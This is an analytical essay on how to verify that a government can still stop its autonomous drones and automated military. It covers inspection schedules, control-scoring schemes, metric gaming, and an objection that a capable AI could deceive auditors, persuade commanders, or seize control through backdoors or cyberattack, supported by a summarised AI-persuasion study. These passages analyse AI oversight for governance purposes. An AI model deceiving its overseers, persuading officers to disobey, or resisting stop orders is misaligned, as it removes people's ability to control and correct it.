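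The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, considered the result from 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and the United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. In a United Nations vote in October, 163 states had backed negotiations, five had voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and nine had abstained, including China. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block what most members wanted.

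The conference finished early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will recommend its legal form in 2028. They have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

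Until at least 2028, this process will not give foreign inspectors the right to find out whether the president can stop his drones. Even a binding treaty similar to the current draft would need an added provision to give them that right.

### Whether to want an adversary in control

A neighbouring government may have an interest in helping the president keep control of his army. Fujimoto and Benz argue that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their military systems, because fully autonomous forces pursuing military goals without compassion could be more dangerous than hostile people.

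They cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when computers reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the warning false and did not follow the procedure for passing it on. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Override adds a more practical reason. If the president signs a ceasefire and his drones keep attacking, the neighbour has to go on fighting a force that nobody can negotiate with. Deterrence also depends on the president's control, because a threat against him restrains his drones only if they obey him.

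But a president who can stop his drones can also direct them better. A neighbour who expects him to invade might prefer that his army malfunction, as long as it does so inside his own borders. Human control does not guarantee compassion, since people ordered and carried out the worst massacres of the last century. Petrov's case shows the value of a person who questions a warning, which is different from being able to halt a weapon already in action.

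Each side can also easily mistake the other's demand for human control for a trick. Humans are slower than automated systems, so each side benefits if the other keeps humans in its chain of command, whether or not it does the same. The demand is credible only if both sides accept it, and each will want proof that the other has complied. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance.

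Proof also carries a risk, because an inspector who sees which substation can stop the president's drones learns what to bomb. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the general objection that transparency can expose military weaknesses. A partial check would reveal less. For example, the president could let foreign inspectors pick one robot out of a hundred and watch his engineers cut its power, without showing them a map of his depots.

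The case for insisting on inspections is strongest when both sides would lose from a runaway force, as with nuclear weapons or a ceasefire both want to keep. It is much weaker when one side is planning to attack. In either case, a government should offer to submit to the same inspections before expecting an adversary to accept them.

### How often to look

An honest inspector with full access can still miss a loss of control if he inspects too rarely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its goals for how often to inspect on roughly how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

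| Material | Estimated time to make bomb parts | IAEA's goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The time between checks must be shorter than the time it takes for what they check to change. The IAEA does not fully achieve this, because its checks can be a month apart and the material they check can change in ten days. Inspecting every plant weekly would be expensive, so its goals are a compromise.

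The same principle applies to a faction's control over its force. Let c be the time from the start of a change until it is too late to reverse, a the time needed to analyse what a check finds, and r the time needed to respond. In the worst case, the change begins just after a check and goes unseen for the whole interval T until the next one. The faction can still reverse it only if

T + a + r < c, or T < c − a − r

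Suppose the president disbands a division of 10,000 soldiers. After six months most of them have other jobs and the army has sold the barracks, so he would have to start again from nothing. If inspectors need a month to confirm what they have seen and he needs a month to reverse the order, then

T < 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 months

A visit every three months would be enough. A yearly exchange of data like the Vienna Document's would be too infrequent, because he could disband the division in January and nobody would see it in the figures until December.

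Suppose a software update makes the drones ignore stop orders, and every drone installs it within 20 minutes. If analysing the software takes a week, the formula gives a negative number, so no schedule of visits is frequent enough. Daily inspections would cost 365 times as much as yearly ones and would still find the change too late.

The solution is to slow the change down. Engineers could fit the drones with a lock that accepts an update only 14 days after people have deposited a copy with the inspectors. If the inspectors need five days to analyse the copy and two to block the update, they have to check for new copies at least once every seven days, which is practical. The lock must be hardware that the machines cannot replace while repairing each other. If the inspectors come from a rival state, they could check the lock and the waiting period without reading the source code, but they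 would then have to trust the president's engineers to analyse the update.

The formula assumes that a change lasts until the next visit. A division cannot disband and reassemble between two inspections, but someone could load altered software on Tuesday and restore the old version before the inspectors arrive on Friday. The inspectors need a trace that outlasts the change, such as a record that nobody can erase, kept inside the lock.

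Regular visits are also predictable, and an officer who knows the date can hire stand-ins. Surprise visits prevent this but may leave long gaps. If they come at random, on average every m months, the chance that none falls within a period of w months is

e^(−w/m)

If visits come at random, once every two months on average, the chance that none falls in the division's four-month window is e⁻², or about 14%. A fixed visit every three months would guarantee at least one in that window, and a few surprise visits in between would still catch some of the stand-ins.

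## Combining the measures into a judgement

Inspectors found that the junta's drones pass every stop drill. The junta has 8,000 armed people and needs 5,400 to hold 30 sites, and 27 of its 30 depots obeyed a test order sent by courier. But its soldiers could hold a substation for only 24 hours, while a depot has fuel for 72, and it would need 21 months to rebuild a human force but could survive for only three. The junta can't tell from three good results and two bad ones whether it could stop its machines, because that depends on how the results combine.

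### Taking the lowest score or adding them up

The two published scoring schemes for military AI combine their measures in opposite ways. Sahoo's Control Quality Score is the lowest of six numbers between 0 and 1:

- how closely the machines' reading of an order matches what the operator meant
- how much their behaviour changes after a correction
- how closely their beliefs match the operator's
- how much of their allowance for irreversible actions is left
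- how recently they and the operator last confirmed that they had the same picture
- what fraction of the swarm responds properly

Using the lowest value as the overall score assumes that strength in one measure cannot make up for weakness in another. At the worst moment of Sahoo's invented drone mission, the six values are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The score is therefore 0.58, while the average would have been 0.78.

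The rule works only if 0.5 is equally bad on every measure, which isn't the case here. Machines that have used half their allowance for irreversible actions score 0.5 on that measure, which may be normal halfway through a mission. Sahoo sets the alert for that measure at 0.3, yet an overall score of 0.5 triggers restrictions. The swarm measure also stays at 1.0 while one of the eight drones is still largely ignoring its commander.

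Nayak and colleagues score cyber weapons on five measures, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Override has a weight of 0.30, understanding and prediction 0.25 each, and time to intervene and auditing 0.10 each. This method assumes that strength on one measure can make up for weakness on another. If a weapon's override score falls by 0.5, its total falls by 0.15, and a rise of 0.6 in understanding restores the total. A weapon that nobody could abort would still total 0.70 if it had full marks for everything else, while the highest total among the paper's eleven real operations was 0.66.

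Nayak and colleagues point out this problem. A weapon with 0.60 for override and full marks elsewhere totals 0.88, just above their pass mark of 0.875 for a target that is 85% likely to be civilian. They therefore require a separate check of each dimension, which brings their method closer to Sahoo's. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses a third rule. It multiplies an AI model's scores for motive, capability and evasion, so a zero on any one makes the risk zero.

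Nobody has tested either military scheme against known cases of control kept or lost. Sahoo applies the measures only to the invented mission and says that they still need calibrating. Nayak and colleagues scored real operations from public reports, but those reports don't establish which operations their owners could actually have aborted, so there were no right answers to compare the scores with. As a partial check, they had three copies of a language model score the same cases. The three sets of scores were close, but no real operation scored above 0.37. An invented defensive system, the only system that had originally passed, fell from 0.91 to between 0.80 and 0.82 and now failed.

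Even a well-tested version of either scheme would not answer the junta's question, because neither measures whether a faction could impose its will on a force that refused to obey.

### Links within a route, and routes side by side

Economists have a neater way to decide between these rules. The amount of a public good may depend on the sum of everybody's contributions, as economists used to assume, or on the smallest or largest contribution, the two alternatives Hirshleifer (1983) described in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work put into it. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point matters most. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

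A faction may have up to three routes for overriding its automated forces. Each route is only as strong as its weakest link, because every link in it has to hold.

A route is usually even less reliable than its weakest link, because the links' probabilities multiply, as in the junta's seven-step command chain. Routes combine the other way. If they work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and are independent, then

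P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

This can never be lower than the probability for the best route.

The five measures therefore don't belong in one average. Each is evidence about particular links:

| Measure | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| Response to stop orders | Stop order |
| Human control of infrastructure | Supply cut-off |
| Human share, by role and site | Supply cut-off and human force |
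| Human command chains | Supply cut-off and human force |
| Rebuild time | Whether the faction could survive using any route |

The junta's stop drills are evidence only about machines that obey. Its supply cut-off fails because 24 hours is less than 72, and more soldiers would not change that. That leaves human force. The junta has enough people and a working chain to most depots, but nobody knows whether those people could beat the machines. It may therefore be able to stop its automated force, but if it did, it would probably fall within three months for lack of police.

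### Two invented factions

The next numbers are illustrative. The stop-order score is the chance that the order works if the machines are willing to obey. Each of the other two scores is the chance that its route works even if the machines resist.

| | Faction A | Faction B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Supply cut-off | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Human force | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Best single route | 0.9 | 0.6 |
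| At least one works, if independent | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Best route without the stop order | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| At least one works without the stop order, if independent | 0.28 | 0.84 |

A has the best single route, and with all three routes available it is very slightly ahead of B. But its lead depends on the machines obeying the stop order. Without that route, A's best falls to 0.2, while B still has 0.6.

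How much this matters depends on how likely the machines are to refuse. Let u be the probability that they refuse when the faction needs to stop them. A's overall chance is

0.93 × (1 − u) + 0.28 × u

and B's is

0.92 × (1 − u) + 0.84 × u

With unrounded figures, A is ahead only if u is below about 1.4%. A ruler would prefer A's position only if he were extremely sure of his machines, and passing drills could not make him that sure.

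B's 0.84 is probably too high, because supply cut-off and human force are rarely independent. Suppose each 0.6 consists of a 75% chance that the leader's order reaches his people and an 80% chance that they then succeed. If both routes use the same couriers, the chance that at least one works is

0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.72

If both also need the same soldiers in the same places, it falls to 0.6. The beta-factor model can give a rough correction when a faction knows its routes share something but not exactly what.

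Real scores would need repeated trials and a precise definition of success, such as stopping 95% of the machines within 24 hours while they resist. If people cut off a depot in six attempts out of ten, the best estimate is 0.6, but the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. That range covers most of the difference between the two factions. The trials would also have to include depots that resist, and a faction can only imitate that resistance. An assessor should widen the range when the figures come from an unreliable observer.

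Above all, somebody would need a set of past cases in which factions tried to override automated forces and either succeeded or failed, and no such set exists. Until one does, an assessor would do better to report two rough grades, one for a force that obeys and one for a force that doesn't, than a single precise number.

### When the alarm should sound

Each of these measures can decline gradually while the ability to override disappears all at once. If the junta loses 100 armed people a month, its force will shrink from 8,000 to 5,400 in 26 months. The loss is the same every month, but in the 27th the junta can no longer hold all 30 sites, which may ruin its plan if it needs them all.

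An opponent that responds to weakness can make the change sharper. Varian's sketch of computer security compares the defender's and attacker's costs per unit of effort, each divided by what that side stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only moderate effort. If it is higher, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make its maximum effort. Suppose both sides value control at 100 and the junta's cost per unit of effort is 2. A misaligned force with a cost of 2.1 gives up, but one with a cost of 1.9 fights. Cheaper robots could therefore lead the force to fight even if nothing changed on the junta's side. The sketch assumes that each side responds perfectly to the other, so a real change would probably be less sharp.

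A faction can sometimes lose control without any earlier decline to observe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how outsiders or insiders could take over an automated military through backdoors, inserted instructions or cyberattack. A successful cyberattack would transfer control of the force from its owner to the attacker. The score for the faction's stop order could fall from 0.9 to 0 in one night, and the only useful warning would be that its other two routes had been weak for years.

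For gradual losses, the alarm has to sound early enough for the faction to rebuild. The junta needs 5,400 people, loses 100 a month and would wait 21 months for trained replacements, so the alarm level is

5,400 + 21 × 100 = 7,500

If up to a tenth of the people on the payroll may not exist, the payroll must list at least 7,500 / 0.9, or about 8,330, to guarantee 7,500 real people. The junta lists only 8,000, so by this measure the alarm should already have sounded, even though the junta seems to have 2,600 people to spare.

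An early alarm will often be wrong. Suppose a faction holds 1,000 inspections, and in 50 of them it is losing the ability to override its forces. An alarm that catches 90% of those cases, but also sounds in 10% of the others, gives 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the faction responds to an alarm. Suppose losing override does 100 units of harm, and responding to a true alarm always prevents the loss. If the response is to recount the soldiers and stop dismissing them, which does 1 unit of harm each time, the responses do 140 units of harm in total and prevent 4,500. If the response is to shut the whole force down, which does 60 units each time, they do 8,400 units of harm to prevent the same 4,500. With a stricter alarm that caught 30 of the 50 cases and gave 19 false alarms, shutdowns would do roughly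 as much harm as they prevented, but the faction would miss 20 real losses. It makes sense to use a sensitive alarm for minor precautions and a stricter one for drastic action.

If six independent measures each read too low one time in 20, at least one will do so in about 26% of inspections. Using the lowest reading as the overall judgement therefore produces many false alarms, while a weighted sum tends to miss a serious failure that shows up in only one measure.

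False alarms also do harm that is hard to put in a formula. Staff who have investigated ten of them will be slower to investigate the eleventh. Sahoo adds that an adversary could push the scores down so that the safeguards restrict machines that are working properly. A neighbour planning an invasion, for example, would benefit if the junta grounded its own drones. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret or varying them within approved limits, though commanders would then find it harder to know what standard they had to meet.

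### When officials aim at the number

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Measures of override are likely to become unreliable in the same way as soon as anyone's budget or promotion depends on them.

Suppose the junta requires every depot to have a human commander who can shut it down. In the first year, each commander has a key that opens the main breaker. In the second, engineers rewire the depots to restart faster after a fault, and the key now only sends a request to the control software. By the third, each commander has so many screens to watch that he approves whatever comes up. The junta's report still shows 30 commanders at 30 depots, because a count of commanders doesn't reflect how much control they have lost.

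Each of those decisions could be an honest attempt to make the depots work better. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical drift of a similar kind across whole armies. Human operators command the drone fleets at first, but AI becomes so much better at managing large groups that it takes over almost all control. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that human involvement in military command could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". Counting operators would not reveal this loss of control, because their number would stay the same.

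Officials may also aim for the threshold. If the rule is 60 armed people per site, and all 30 sites report 60 or 61, the assessor should suspect that commanders are writing down the number they need. Nayak and colleagues describe a hypothetical defensive system that passed narrowly, then failed when somebody else scored it. They warn that any system designed to score just above a threshold is likely to do the same.

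An assessor can slow this decay by testing what people can do instead of counting the posts they hold. For example, he could pick one depot at random each month and watch its commander shut it down with the control software disconnected. This test would have exposed the rewired key in the second year. It also helps to change the details of the tests and to keep some measures out of everyone's performance targets. These precautions will become less effective over time, because both the commanders and the machines will learn to prepare for the new tests.

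### An opponent cleverer than the people counting

All of this could be useless against a sufficiently capable AI. It might persuade the depot commanders to stay loyal to it, deceive the auditors, and plan around the couriers, while every measure still looked sound. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, sets out the general argument that AI surpasses human intelligence, that a far more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit people, and that people therefore cannot control it or bargain with it. The deceptive nuclear command system that Fujimoto and Benz imagined is one example.

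The gap in ability might also open quickly. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect AI to cause human extinction also tend to expect that automated AI research will soon speed up progress dramatically. If they are right, a faction that needs 21 months to rebuild could face a much more capable opponent by the time it finishes.

Persuasion is the part of this objection with the best evidence. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, that tested AI against skilled humans. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities.

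In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
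|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them reduced the AI's lead but did not remove it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

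The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

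A faction could use that result by allowing the network to send its officers only short coded orders and not to converse with them. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an AI slowed to human speed was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

The effects also faded. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. This should not reassure the president much, because he needs his officers to obey on one particular night, and a force that talks to them daily can renew its influence at any time.

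Moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points still falls far short of talking an officer out of an order that his life may depend on. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, were talking to strangers and had at most £1 at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues add that checks on who can use a communication system may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets. Those checks would protect an officer with a paper code book better than one who takes his orders from a screen. The experiments used models available by spring 2026, so they can't establish how much more persuasive a far more capable AI would be.

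### How far physical limits help

The main reply to the objection is that intelligence does not remove physical and organisational limits. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, develops it with a simulation of an agent trying to make discoveries. With probability β, a measure of its intelligence, the agent picks the most promising idea to test. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful one is

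β + (1 − β) × r

If r is 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the cleverer agent is about 4.8 times faster. Its advantage cannot exceed 9 times (0.9 / 0.1), however small r is. Slow tests delay even a perfect agent, which needed about 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, as in the physical world, and about 9 when each test took one. Adding slow approvals at ten points in the fast version cut the cleverer agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

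The ceiling follows from the model's assumption that intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests, so a cleverer agent cannot design a faster test or learn more from the same result. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, "not an empirical model of deployed AI systems".

The argument about organisations does not depend on the simulation. Luuk accepts that an AI may manipulate people, but argues that persuading one person need not give it decisive authority if several must approve independently. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning over each of three officials. If it needs all three to unlock a weapon, its chance of success is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if a stop order needs the same three approvals, the AI can block it by winning over any one of them, and its chance of doing so is 27%. With the same 10% chance for each person, an override that needed all 30 depot commanders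 to resist the AI would work only 4% of the time. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but an argument that convinces one person may well convince the others.

Luuk also lists conditions under which the reply fails. Purely digital attacks can run at machine speed, and an AI may get past the safeguards before anyone responds. If every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligent AI will find, controls are ultimately futile, although Luuk thinks this does not follow from superintelligence alone. Organisations also have a commercial incentive to remove approvals that slow them down.

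A faction faces a bigger difficulty. Luuk argues against a takeover within days or weeks, and recommends that people limit what an AI can control. The president's machines had three years, and he had already given them the weapons. An AI cannot make 72 hours of fuel last a month, but in three years it could have a good reason to order larger fuel tanks, and somebody would probably approve the purchase, so physical limits help the president only if people keep checking them.

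The objection is strongest against measures of what people will do, such as whether officers would obey an order, and weaker against a dipstick reading from a fuel tank that an engineer chose at random. It also applies mainly to good results, since a force that wants to look controllable has very little reason to fake an empty barracks. However clever the president's machines are, if his inspectors find 300 guards where he expected 800, he should believe them.
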